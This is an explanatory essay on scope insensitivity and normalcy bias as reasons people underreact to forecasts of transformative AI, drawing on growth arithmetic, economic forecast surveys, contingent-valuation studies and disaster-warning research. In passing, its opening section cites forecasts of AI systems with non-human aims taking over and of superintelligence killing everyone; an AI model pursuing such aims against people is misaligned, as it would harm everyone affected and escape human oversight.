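# Scope insensitivity and the difficulty of imagining transformative technological change

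## What size of change is being predicted

Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, is the tendency to value or react to a problem in much the same way even when its size changes greatly. For example, a donor might give the same sum to help three hundred flooded households as to help three hundred thousand. Normalcy bias is the tendency to disbelieve or play down a warning and expect life to go on as before, as when a resident hears an evacuation order and carries on cooking dinner.

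Both ideas are relevant to how people understand forecasts about artificial intelligence. Some forecasters expect AI to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, but in years rather than generations. Many people hear this only as "a big change". Whether they are missing something depends on the forecast, and forecasts differ enormously.

### Transformative AI

AI at the upper end of these claims is usually called "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016) set out the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a category for the largest effects a technology could have, and he judged that farming and industry had mattered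 most in history.

He knew this left a lot to judgement and added a more detailed version, under which any one of three things would qualify. The first is AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then drives a transition of this size. The second is AI that could perform the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or for more than half of the world's wages, unaided and for roughly what it would cost to employ people. The third is a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a transition directly.

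All of these concern effects on the world. This distinguishes the term from "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can, and from "superintelligence", a system that far exceeds people in virtually every domain. A system that could read the scientific literature and design good experiments might be transformative while lacking many abilities that children have.

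Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, defined transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in half or more of economically useful work, and noted that the field had no agreed threshold. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises the more basic problem that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of.

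In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. He finds this understandable, because it sounds like talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. To show the size of change he meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. So a person can agree that AI will be "transformative" while imagining a change about as large as the one smartphones brought. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) calls the view that AI will be transformative "pretty mainstream", and its list of possible transformations runs from faster medical research to a takeover by AI systems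 that do not share human aims.

### The arithmetic of growth

Economic growth provides a crude common scale for comparing predictions. An economy that grows at a rate *g* each year is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its starting size after *n* years, and it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that world output per person grew by about 2.07% a year between 1950 and 2024. At a rounded rate of 2%, an economy is 1.22 times larger after ten years and takes about 35 years to double. People notice this growth over a working life, mostly by looking back. At 30% a year, the economy is 13.8 times larger after ten years and doubles every 2.6 years. Growing 13.8-fold at 2% would take about 132 years, roughly the time from the 1890s to the present. After twenty-five years, the economy would be 1.6 times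 its original size at 2% and roughly 700 times at 30%.

Growth of 30% a year for twenty-five years is an illustration, and readers need not believe that an economy could sustain it. The 30% figure comes from the debate itself. In 2021, Tom Davidson, a researcher on the economics of AI, defined "explosive growth" as growth above 30% a year. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu kept that threshold but specified that world output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes a quick rebound from a crash. They chose the threshold because it is about ten times the growth rate of today's leading economies. Whether any economy will ever reach it is in dispute.

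Growth rates also don't measure some of what forecasters fear, since a chart of output could look unremarkable until the day of a catastrophe. O'Neill and colleagues quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, as saying that he mainly expects growth of 5% a year until that happens.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The best current evidence for the low end is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which collected forecasts for the United States from 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, and groups of skilled forecasters and members of the public. The median economist expects economic growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, compared with 2.4% over the past five years.

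On average, these economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in the "moderate" scenario, AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person five days. They see AI as another general-purpose technology, useful nearly everywhere, and expect its effects to arrive slowly because electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to show up in national output. When the survey asked them to suppose that AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which they thought 14% likely, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s rose to 3.5% a year. The AI specialists' median rose to 5.3%.

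Some estimates are lower still. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is at the other end. He wrote in 2024 that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. The most prominent current forecast of this kind is about capability and gives no growth rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026). The same report quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks today's systems are nowhere near humans' general capabilities.

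| Yearly growth | Who or what it describes | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Roughly the world trend per person since 1950 | 35 years | 1.22 times |
| 2.5% | Median economist, United States (Karger and colleagues) | 28 years | 1.28 times |
| 3.5% | Median economist for the late 2040s, if AI progress is rapid | 20 years | 1.41 times |
| 5.3% | Median AI specialist, same assumption | 13 years | 1.68 times |
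| 30% | The threshold for explosive growth (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

Even specialists can misjudge differences this large. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, reports that published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%. He then compares Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.71% productivity gain with the economist Anton Korinek's scenario of 18% growth, and calls the difference 25-fold. But the 0.71% is a total over ten years, while the 18% is an annual rate. If both are converted to annual rates and ordinary growth is subtracted from Korinek's figure, the difference is more than 200-fold.

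The argument that AI could push growth beyond its historical range rests on the claim that people are the one input to production that more spending cannot quickly increase. If AI could do the work of people, an economy could spend its output on more AI workers, whose output would pay for still more. Erdil and Besiroglu explored this in a simple model with no technological progress. They estimated that an AI system equivalent to one worker would cost about $15,000, based on hardware prices and a rough guess at how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, growth in the model exceeds 30% a year as long as the economy saves and invests about a fifth of its output, as Western countries have done before.

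That result rests on a large assumption, that AI can replace human labour across the board with software as efficient as the brain. Critics doubt this, and they also doubt that output would grow as predicted even if it were true. Regulation could slow deployment, and the supply of land and energy can't be expanded at will. If some essential tasks resist automation, they would limit total output, however cheap the rest becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine such objections and found none decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warned against placing much confidence in that estimate.

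In the fastest scenarios, AI speeds up AI research and so improves itself ever more quickly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how strong this loop would have to be to accelerate with no growth in human labour or computing power. Each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of what AI models can do, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual effect has been 9% since AI coding agents came into use, but they think it has been rising and do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

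### Likelihood, size and response

Arguments about AI often mix three separate questions: how likely the change is, how large it would be if it happened, and how people should respond to it. Karger and colleagues similarly complain that economic forecasts about AI tend to mix the technology's progress with its effects and with policy choices.

O'Neill and colleagues think the published forecasts diverge mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not, which would make the disagreement one about likelihood. Karger and colleagues could test that explanation because they asked everyone to imagine the same level of AI progress. The forecasts still stayed far apart, and most of the long-run disagreement was about how large an effect highly capable AI would have on the economy. This evidence is more direct, though it covers one country and a modest number of experts.

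Indifference to a forecast doesn't by itself show scope insensitivity. Suppose three people hear that AI may remake the economy within a decade, and all of them shrug. The first thinks it won't happen. The second thinks it will, but pictures something like the arrival of the internet. The third accepts the forecast in full but can't think of anything useful to do about it. Only the second has misjudged the size of the predicted change. To show scope insensitivity, a researcher would have to hold the likelihood fixed, vary the size, and find that people's reactions hardly change.

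"Ordinary person" here means someone who has no specialist knowledge of AI, little influence over the outcome, and other things to attend to. The term refers to a person's situation, not their intelligence, so a surgeon or a judge usually fits. The puzzle is why so many such people do not seem to distinguish a change the size of the internet from one the size of the industrial revolution, even though the two would leave them in very different worlds.

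There are four main explanations. One is that feelings do not grow in proportion to numbers, so a thirteenfold change affects people hardly more than a doubling. Another is that people treat warnings as part of ordinary life and carry on as before until something around them visibly goes wrong. A third is that people may imagine the future using what they already know, and so picture a very different world as this one with better gadgets. Finally, people may not be making an error at all, because a muted response is reasonable when experts dispute a dramatic claim and the listener can do little about it.

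More than one of these explanations could be true of the same person, but they differ in what would change the reaction. If the obstacle is feeling, a side-by-side comparison of sizes might help. If it is how people interpret warnings, seeing others prepare should matter more than any figure. If people can't imagine the changed world, they need a concrete picture of it. If they are reasonably reserved, better evidence or something worth doing should change their reaction.

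## The view that feeling does not grow with numbers

A flood that drowns a thousand people is a thousand times worse, measured in deaths, than a flood that drowns one, but few people would say it feels a thousand times worse. Writers who explain muted reactions to huge problems by scope insensitivity treat this gap as a general fact about the mind. On their account, people respond mostly to the kind of thing that is happening and only slightly to how much of it there is. The *scope insensitivity* entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, states the claim in its strong form, that the human brain can't emotionally represent large quantities.

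If this view is right, someone who is unmoved by a forecast of an AI-driven industrial revolution would react just as flatly to large numbers of drowning birds, polluted lakes or refugees in danger, so the reaction is not specific to technology. The evidence for the view comes from those other cases.

### What shoppers would pay to save birds

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected a damages claim that would include what people lose when wildlife they will never see dies. Economists estimate such losses by surveying people about their willingness to pay, which is the most they would pay for something that isn't sold on a market. Exxon hired researchers at Research Triangle Institute to examine how accurate these surveys are.

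Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, reasoned that if survey answers measure value, people should offer more money to save more birds. They recruited 1,205 shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area. Atlanta suited the study because it lies outside the Central Flyway, the birds' migration route, so few shoppers would ever hunt or watch these birds.

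Each shopper read that migrating waterfowl die when they land in open ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, and that a federal rule could require the owners to cover the ponds with wire netting. Oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. The shopper then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year to prevent these deaths. The booklets were assigned at random and put the deaths at about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 a year.

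The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in all three groups, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The average offer per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

Desvousges and colleagues were looking only for some reliable increase in the amounts people offered, not a proportional one, which would have been absurd. At $80 for 2,000 birds, a proportional answer for 200,000 would be $8,000 a year, more than anyone expects a household to pay. They found no reliable increase, but individual answers varied so widely that they could have missed a small one. The shoppers also read that much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent, or about 2 percent of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl were dying, so the problem looked small in all three versions to anyone who went by the share instead of the count.

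A companion experiment with 1,607 other shoppers gave a similar result. Some put a value on a plan for local centres that would prevent most of the environmental damage from oil spills of under 50,000 gallons. Others put a value on the same plan with regional centres added for larger spills. Shoppers offered no more for the larger plan, and when they could name their own figure, the average was higher for the smaller one.

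The researchers concluded that such surveys are too inaccurate to set damages, a conclusion that favored Exxon. Economists still dispute whether the surveys are sound. The researchers did not settle why the answers stayed about the same as the numbers grew.

### An image has no size

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that people who put a dollar figure on a public issue are expressing an attitude, and that economists are wrong to read the figure as a price. Someone who hates the thought of birds drowning in oil answers a survey by expressing the intensity of that feeling in dollars. In their view, the intensity depends on the kind of event, and people do not multiply it by the number of birds.

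*Scope Insensitivity* (Yudkowsky, 2007) quotes a proposed explanation based on a mental image of a typical case, here an exhausted bird soaked in oil and unable to get away. On this account, a shopper who reads about the ponds pictures this bird and turns the strength of the resulting feeling into a sum of money. Shoppers asked about 200,000 birds picture the same bird as those asked about 2,000, because nobody can picture even 2,000 birds at once.

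The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later restated the point in a passage quoted on Bookmate, a reading app. If saving birds were an economic good, he writes, its value would be "sum-like". The weight of a bag of apples is sum-like because it rises with every apple, whereas the look of a typical apple stays the same however full the bag gets. People asked to value saving a number of birds answer based on a typical bird.

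Yudkowsky allows that a big number can stir a little feeling of its own. He suggests that people add this to the feeling from the image, when they ought to be multiplying. As a formula:

response = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *n*

Here *a* is the amount the image contributes, *n* is the number of victims, and *b* is the small amount that each tenfold increase adds. A line through the first and last groups of the bird study has an *a* of about $67 and a *b* of about $4, so the image accounts for most of the money.

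The same essay collects similar results. Toronto residents would pay little more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region of it. Residents of four western American states offered only 28% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. When Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten, the amount people offered did not change.

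Yudkowsky also gives a rival explanation, which he calls the purchase of moral satisfaction. People may spend enough to feel that they have done their duty, and that amount depends on their character and their bank balance, not on the number of birds. He does not choose between the two explanations, but the purchase of moral satisfaction can only happen where someone is asked to give. A person who hears a forecast about AI is usually not asked for anything, so if scope insensitivity is at work there, the mental image is the more likely cause.

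An experiment with pandas supports the image account more directly. Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich (2004) asked people how much they would donate to save either one panda or four, according to *Frozen by stress* (Li, Liu and Li, 2019). When the pandas appeared in a form that stirred feeling, people offered about as much for one as for four. When plain dots represented the pandas, people offered significantly more for four. So people can take account of quantity, and they did when the presentation stirred less feeling. This counts against the strongest version of the view, because the failure seems to come from judging by feeling, and people can judge in other ways.

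Li and colleagues looked for the pattern in ordinary shopping by asking 248 Americans online for the most they would pay for five Beatles CDs and for ten. People who reported little stress offered about $48 for five and $59 for ten. People who reported a lot of stress offered about $56 and $58, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Most people don't value ten Beatles CDs twice as much as five, so neither group was necessarily making a mistake, and a correlation can't show that stress caused the difference between the groups. But the results suggest that insensitivity to quantity extends beyond charity and varies with a person's state of mind.

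### Feeling that grows, but too slowly

People's responses often do increase with the numbers, which wouldn't happen if they depended only on the image. In one survey that Yudkowsky cites, raising the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about six hundredfold raised willingness to pay about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

According to Weber's law, the smallest change in light or sound that a person can notice is a roughly constant fraction of what is already there. People easily notice one extra candle in a room lit by a single candle, but not in a room lit by two hundred. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) proposed that people perceive deaths in the same way and called this psychophysical numbing.

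Suppose, purely for illustration, that feeling grows as the 0.3 power of the number of victims:

*F*(*n*) = *n*⁰·³

Each tenfold increase in the number of victims roughly doubles the feeling. If one victim produces 1 unit of feeling, ten produce about 2, a hundred about 4, a thousand about 8 and a million about 63. A problem a hundred times larger therefore feels about four times as bad. The feeling per victim keeps shrinking, and the thousand-and-first victim adds about one four-hundredth of what the first did.

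The same exponent can be calculated for real answers. If a problem grows by a factor *r* and the response by a factor *s*, the exponent is ln *s* / ln *r*. A proportional response gives an exponent of 1 and complete insensitivity gives 0. The exponent is about 0.22 for the drinking-water answers and about 0.02 for the bird answers, between the smallest and largest versions. An exponent of 0.3 therefore assumes somewhat more sensitivity to scale than either survey found.

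Fetherstonhaugh's group asked people about a health programme that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees. People supported it far more when the refugees lived in a camp of 11,000 than when they lived in a camp of 250,000. Diminishing response predicts this. The programme cuts the number in danger from 11,000 to 6,500 in the small camp, and from 250,000 to 245,500 in the large one, where the response curve is nearly flat. With an exponent of 0.3, the drop in bad feeling is about ten times as large in the small camp.

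They found the same thing with disease. People thought a possible cure had to save far more lives to be worth funding if the disease was killing 290,000 people a year than if it was killing 15,000. If this pattern holds, saving a given number of lives seems to matter less when more people are dying.

The bird and refugee results both fit the slogan that feeling doesn't grow with numbers, but they show different failures. The bird result suggests that the shoppers ignored the number of birds. The people judging the refugee programme paid close attention to a number, but it was the proportion of lives saved rather than how many.

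### Numbers with no clear place

The idea of diminishing response assumes that a person knows how big a number is but fails to feel it. Sometimes people misjudge the size itself. "Million" and "billion" sound alike and often appear in similar sentences, so someone can use both words correctly without a firm sense of how far apart they are. On a line from a thousand to a billion, a million belongs about a thousandth of the way along. A person who thinks of thousand, million and billion as three even steps would put it in the middle, and would misjudge quantities given in millions and billions before having any emotional response to them.

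The incomes of the very rich offer a good test, because people have financial and political reasons to care about them. In *Selective insensitivity to income held by the richest* (2024), Szaszi, Habibnia and colleagues asked 990 Americans to estimate how much a household in their county needs to earn to reach various income percentiles. People put the threshold for the top 1% much too low, but did not underestimate lower thresholds as much. A second group of 834 made the same error even though they could bet a small bonus on their accuracy, and those who bet all of it did no better than those who bet nothing.

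These people might have lacked information, since few of them meet the very rich. So the researchers invented two societies of 100 people each, identical except that the richest person in one was vastly richer. For each society, participants clicked through all 100 faces, saw each person's income for a second and a half, and then estimated the average income of each fifth of the population. The average income of the top fifth differed by about $254,000 between the two societies, but the typical participant put the difference at $50,000.

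In the society with the very rich individual, that person's share of all income ranged from 35% to 50%, depending on which version a participant saw, but this did not reliably change participants' estimates. When the researchers spread extra income across the nine people just below the richest in a further experiment, participants did not underestimate the top fifth. They had much more trouble with one enormous number than with several large ones.

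Some of this may be a problem of memory and arithmetic, since it is hard to average twenty incomes seen briefly, especially when one is far larger than the rest. Szaszi and colleagues think several causes are probably at work. But they also asked people to rate how strongly they felt about incomes of different sizes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings rose by 13.9 points when income about doubled, from $58,000 to $121,000, and by 13.7 points when it grew about sixfold, from $593,000 to $3,589,000. On a logarithmic curve, equal multiples would add equal amounts of feeling, so these ratings flatten out faster than a logarithmic curve would, though the scale's upper limit may have compressed the highest ratings.

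### Lives at risk in the brain scanner

All of these studies rely on what people say or offer. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, looked for scope insensitivity in brain activity. Twenty-five people, all but one of them British, lay in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain and read 200 short headlines based on real events. Each headline gave a number of people in danger, from one to tens of thousands, a country and a cause. Two seconds later, a word showed whether those people had lived or died. Participants also saw 100 headlines, mixed in with the others, about credits they might lose. The credits were entries in a lottery for one of two £50 prizes.

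Activity increased in several parts of the brain when more credits were at risk, but when more British lives were at risk, it increased nowhere and decreased in many places. For lives abroad, activity in much of the brain was low for a single person, higher for groups of up to a few hundred, and low again above 500. The researchers tested for this rise and fall after seeing signs of it in the data, though earlier theories had predicted one.

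Psychologists call this decrease the collapse of compassion. It goes further than psychophysical numbing, in which every extra victim still adds some feeling. One suggestion is that people respond to a few individuals with empathy and switch to thinking in statistics as the group grows. The brain area whose activity varied with numbers both at home and abroad is one that people use to take another person's point of view, which no one can do for ten thousand strangers.

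The study had only 25 participants, and activity in a brain region is not the same as a feeling. Some of its results also count against the view that feeling does not grow with numbers. In three regions associated with feeling other people's pain, the difference in activity between learning that people had died and learning that they had survived grew with the number of people. When participants rated the headlines afterwards, they also reported feeling worse about larger numbers. So they were still sensitive to the number of deaths, even though their response to danger faded as the group grew.

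Before scanning, the same participants had imagined being a government minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of several flood-protection projects. To save one person in Britain they gave £13,175 on average. To save five they gave about £14,900 in all, only 13% more. To save 10,812 they gave about £76,000, or £7.04 per person saved. The amount rose a little under sixfold for a group nearly eleven thousand times larger, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.19. The £100,000 ceiling held down the largest sums, but it can't explain why the amounts for one person and for five were nearly identical, because hardly anyone reached the ceiling for either.

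### From birds to a changed society

Yudkowsky concluded that people who want to do good have to reason from the numbers, because picturing one struggling bird will never give them a sense of how many there are. In 2008 he applied the idea to existential risks, threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. If people feel the same about 200,000 birds as about 2,000, the death of everyone may feel like one more terrible disaster.

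The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument in *The Precipice* (2020), using nuclear war as an example. He says people regard any nuclear war as an utter disaster, so they fail to distinguish a war between countries with a handful of weapons, which would kill millions, from a war fought with thousands of weapons. The second could kill a thousand times as many people and might destroy humanity's whole future. Ord thinks this helps explain why the risk of extinction gets less attention than its stakes deserve.

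On the 0.3 curve, a thousandfold difference would feel about eightfold, which is small but hard to miss. Ord describes something closer to no difference at all, which sounds like the example of the bird in the oil. People who think of nuclear war picture a mushroom cloud, and it looks the same whether ten more follow or ten thousand. The loss of the future is harder still to feel, because that picture also leaves out the people who would have lived in it.

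People may treat "transformative" AI the way they treat "nuclear war" in Ord's example, as a label for a kind of event, without asking how large the event would be. If so, we should expect most people who meet the term to misunderstand it, as Muehlhauser reports they do.

But applying these findings to transformative technological change is an inference. The experiments concern lives, animals, money and patches of wilderness, which can all be counted, and the experimenters stated the count. People were insensitive to scope in the sense that they had a number in front of them and didn't use it. A society that AI has remade differs from the present one in what work exists, who holds power, how long people live and much else, so there is no single quantity that people could be ignoring.

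Economic growth is the nearest substitute, but the result depends on how growth is measured. Over ten years, an economy grows 1.22-fold at 2% a year and 13.8-fold at 30%. If the 0.3 curve is applied to these totals, the fast future feels about twice as big as the slow one. If it is applied to the amounts added, 0.22 and 12.8, the fast future feels more than three times as big. The psychology gives no basis for choosing between the two measures, a choice that doesn't arise with birds.

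Some of the evidence also suggests that people may be more sensitive to the size of a change when it affects their own lives. In the scanner, activity rose with the number of lottery credits at stake, even though the credits were worth very little and the lives were real. Forecasts about AI concern the listener's own job and savings as well as the fate of strangers. Psychological distance, meaning how remote an event feels, may matter too. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Hannah Chang and Michel Pham in which relying on feeling made people less sensitive to quantity when a decision felt close, but not when it felt distant. If people think of transformative AI as far off, that result suggests they would show less scope insensitivity about it.

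The three mechanisms also don't apply equally well to AI forecasts. Weak knowledge of large numbers matters less here, because 2% and 30% are not large numbers, though people may fail to grasp how growth compounds. Diminishing response would make the gap between an internet-sized change and an industrial revolution feel smaller than it is, but people would still feel a gap and rank the two correctly. It can't by itself explain why someone would hear only "a big change". For that to happen, people have to ignore the number altogether, as the shoppers in Atlanta seem to have done, and respond to something else instead. Psychologists have a good idea what that was in the bird study, but with AI it depends on what people picture when they hear the forecast.

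## The view that people read warnings as part of ordinary life

Scope insensitivity can weaken people's response to a change only once they believe the change is coming. Disaster researchers have studied for decades how people come to believe warnings, and they find that it happens slowly. Residents who hear a flood warning often suspect a mistake, look outside, call a relative and carry on as usual for a while. If people treat forecasts of transformative AI the same way, they will take them for more talk about new technology and go on with their day.

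Omer and Alon (1994), in *The continuity principle*, defined normalcy bias as underestimating the probability of a disaster or the disruption it would cause. Both were reserve officers in the Israeli army's mental health service who had helped coordinate the agencies that dealt with Gulf War victims. Their definition covers misjudging how likely a danger is, as when someone assumes that a siren is only a test, and misjudging how big it is, as when someone carries the rugs upstairs although the water will reach the roof. Most of the evidence from disasters concerns the first kind of mistake.

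### From hearing to acting

In *People's Reactions to Emergency Warnings*, the sociologist Quarantelli (1984) drew on research in more than a dozen countries to describe how people interpret a warning, test their interpretation on others and only then decide what to do. Emergency planners often think of a warning as a signal that sets off a response, and he argued that this view is wrong in almost every respect.

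The flood that struck Denver, Colorado, on 16 June 1965 is one of the best-documented cases. About 3,700 families left their homes, and *Families in Disaster* (Drabek and Boggs, 1968) draws on interviews with a random sample of 278 of them. Dynes and Quarantelli (1973) report more figures from the same research in *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster*.

It takes time for people to hear a warning in the first place. Sorenson and Mileti (1988), in *Warning and Evacuation*, found that emergency services can usually warn a population in three or four hours and half of the public hears from friends and family. In Denver, 52% of the families first heard from radio or television and 26% from friends, neighbours or relatives.

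People who receive a warning then have to decide what it means. In Denver, the first reaction was marked disbelief, whoever the warning came from. Quarantelli found that people believe a warning more readily when someone delivers it in person, when it comes from several sources, and when they can see signs of danger such as smoke or rising water. Listeners are also less likely to believe a radio warning if the station then returns to its usual programmes than if it switches to emergency messages.

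Next, people look for confirmation, mostly from those they know. Only 9% of the Denver households tried to check with officials, while many more rang relatives or talked to neighbours. Drabek reported in 2001 that most people who are asked to leave before a disaster check with four or more sources before they decide. Disaster researchers call this "milling". People also treat what others do as evidence, and Dynes and Quarantelli found that families tend to leave or stay as others do.

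People who believe a warning may still stay, because they also consider what the danger means for them and what they would give up by leaving. Quarantelli found that even people who feel endangered prefer the option that disrupts their lives least. Some stay because they expect looters, although looting after disasters is much rarer than people think. Families wait for missing members before they go. When Hurricane Carla approached the coasts of Texas and Louisiana in 1961, more than half a million people left, but 55% of the population stayed in their own areas despite four days of warning.

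People who act on a warning tend to do so as a group. Of the Denver families who were together before the evacuation, 92% left together. Only 3.5% of the families studied went to an official shelter.

All 278 families in the Denver sample eventually left, so for them disbelief was a stage before action. But because the sample included nobody who stayed behind, we can't use it to estimate how many people never got past disbelief.

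### Minutes at the World Trade Center

After the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, researchers could measure in minutes how long people delayed. The first aircraft hit the north tower at 8:46 a.m. and another hit the south tower 16 minutes later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the official investigation and interviewed more than 1,000 survivors. It interviewed 803 of them by telephone, choosing them at random from people with building passes.

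In the World Trade Center's north tower on September 11, 2001, the median survivor took 3 minutes to start leaving on the lower 76 floors and 5 minutes on floors 77 to 91, nearer the impact. Averill (2005), in *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, reported that most people in the tower had felt the building move or heard a bang, and only 2% had seen the aircraft. At first, 41% thought their own lives were in danger. One person on a floor in the 70s noticed that the ceilings were fine and the lights worked. Another, on a floor in the 60s, remembered documentaries about how safe the building was and went back to the fax machine.

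Some of this delay was probably normalcy bias, but the investigators' statistical results on what predicted a late start are harder to reconcile with simple denial. People who met smoke, damage or other signs of danger were more likely to look for further information and do other things before leaving, which delayed them. In the south tower, people who felt at greater risk also did more checking. If delay came only from refusing to believe in the danger, signs of danger should have shortened it.

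People in the south tower had a harder decision, because for 16 minutes only the north tower had been hit. Around 9:00 a.m. they heard an announcement to return to their offices. One survivor from a floor in the 90s had started back when a supervisor said to ignore the instruction and leave. Of the south tower's survivors, 91% had begun to leave before the second aircraft struck.

Those figures come only from survivors, so they probably understate how common long delays were. Of the about 630 people from the south tower who died, 619 were probably at or above the floors of impact, and some of them may have waited longest. NIST also found that more than twice as many occupants died in the north tower, largely because people in the south tower had used those 16 minutes to start getting out.

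### Where the 80% figure comes from

Popular accounts often put a number on normalcy bias. The Survival Mom's *Normalcy Bias*, a page of emergency advice, gives 80% as a research estimate of how many people show the bias in a real disaster. *The frozen calm of normalcy bias* (2013), from the science and science fiction site io9, is often cited for the figure, but it opens with the looser claim that "by far most people" behave as if they had forgotten the disaster. Other accounts give different numbers. *Remember, it's not cool to overreact* (2022), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, quotes an essay in which 70% of people wait until it is too late.

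It is unclear whether any study produced the 80% figure. The io9 article draws partly on respectable work, including Omer and Alon's paper and a study of deaths in a 1991 cyclone in Bangladesh, but citing real research doesn't by itself support a percentage. To measure such a share, researchers would need a rule for deciding who shows the bias, and the share they find would depend almost entirely on that rule, as Averill's figures for the north tower show.

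| What might count as normalcy bias | Share of north tower survivors (Averill) |
|---|---|
| Took more than a minute to start leaving | 71% |
| Talked to others before leaving | 70% |
| Gathered belongings before leaving | 46% |
| Had not started to leave after 16 minutes | 8% |
| Shut down computers before leaving | 6% |
| Continued working before leaving | 3% |

In the south tower, 78% of people took more than a minute to start leaving, which is close to the famous figure. But it would be strange to call someone biased for taking two minutes to find out why the building next door was on fire. If the bias means carrying on with work, 3% of people in the north tower showed it. The evidence supports the weaker claim that most people pause and check before they act, but not the claim that four people in five fail to recognise a disaster.

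### Delay as good sense

Sociologists who study disasters have long argued that the public responds better to danger than is commonly believed. Dynes and Quarantelli described the usual response to an immediate threat as collective and reasonable. They rejected the popular belief that people panic, freeze or wait helplessly for the authorities, and found panic so rare that it hardly mattered in practice. Quarantelli added that planners often blame people for not listening when their behaviour is "quite understandable". People who receive a warning also have other evidence, such as the state of the river and what they know of their neighbours, and they may have children to find.

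Normalcy bias also can't explain why people delayed if an observer inferred the bias from the delay itself. A father who waits for his daughter to come home from school, a shopkeeper who fears looters and a man who thinks the siren is broken all leave late. Calling all three biased hides the fact that they need different things to get them to leave.

Quarantelli reports that visitors and travellers usually leave at the first sign of danger, often before anyone has told them to, while residents of the same place stay. If a general defect in human thinking caused residents to delay, visitors should delay too. Visitors differ from residents in what they would leave behind and in how familiar the place feels, so an explanation of the delay has to include people's situations as well as their minds.

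Defenders of the term can reply that a sensible procedure may still go wrong in a predictable direction. Looking at how others behave is useful when they know something. When everyone is equally uninformed and watching everyone else, each person's calm reassures the rest. In a slow flood, the resulting delay may be harmless, but in the south tower, about a quarter of the people above the 78th floor were still in or above the impact zone when the aircraft struck.

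The disbelief in Denver also gives defenders some evidence. A careful judge of evidence should trust some sources more than others, but the families at first disbelieved the warnings whatever the source. However, Quarantelli's wider review finds that official and personal warnings carry more weight than others, so the source probably matters more as people keep checking. Dynes and Quarantelli themselves describe a systematic error. Communities that have lived through disasters can develop a tradition for dealing with them, and these communities strongly tend to play down the possible impact of the next one.

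The sociologists seem to be right about the ordinary case. People spend most of the delay that researchers have measured finding out what is happening, and fleeing at every first warning would be no wiser. "Bias" is a fairer word when people keep expecting normal life after they have had time to check, or when they treat the worst event they remember as the worst that can happen.

### Growing used to change

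The view also applies to how people respond to change that is already under way, not just how they respond before a disaster. If people keep revising their idea of what is normal, a society could change enormously without its members ever feeling that anything enormous had happened. Researchers call this a shifting baseline, meaning that people compare the present with the recent past instead of with a fixed starting point.

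Ribbonfarm's *Welcome to the Future Nauseous* (2012), an essay on how people experience technology, makes this argument by extending the idea of normalcy bias a little. It asks readers to look back over their lives and predicts that they will feel no big change in their "gut", even if they can see it intellectually. It argues that this applies to artists and futurists too, because the cultural edge is as frozen in time as the mainstream. It also asks how a species that denies the future so effectively still manages to prepare for it and even create it.

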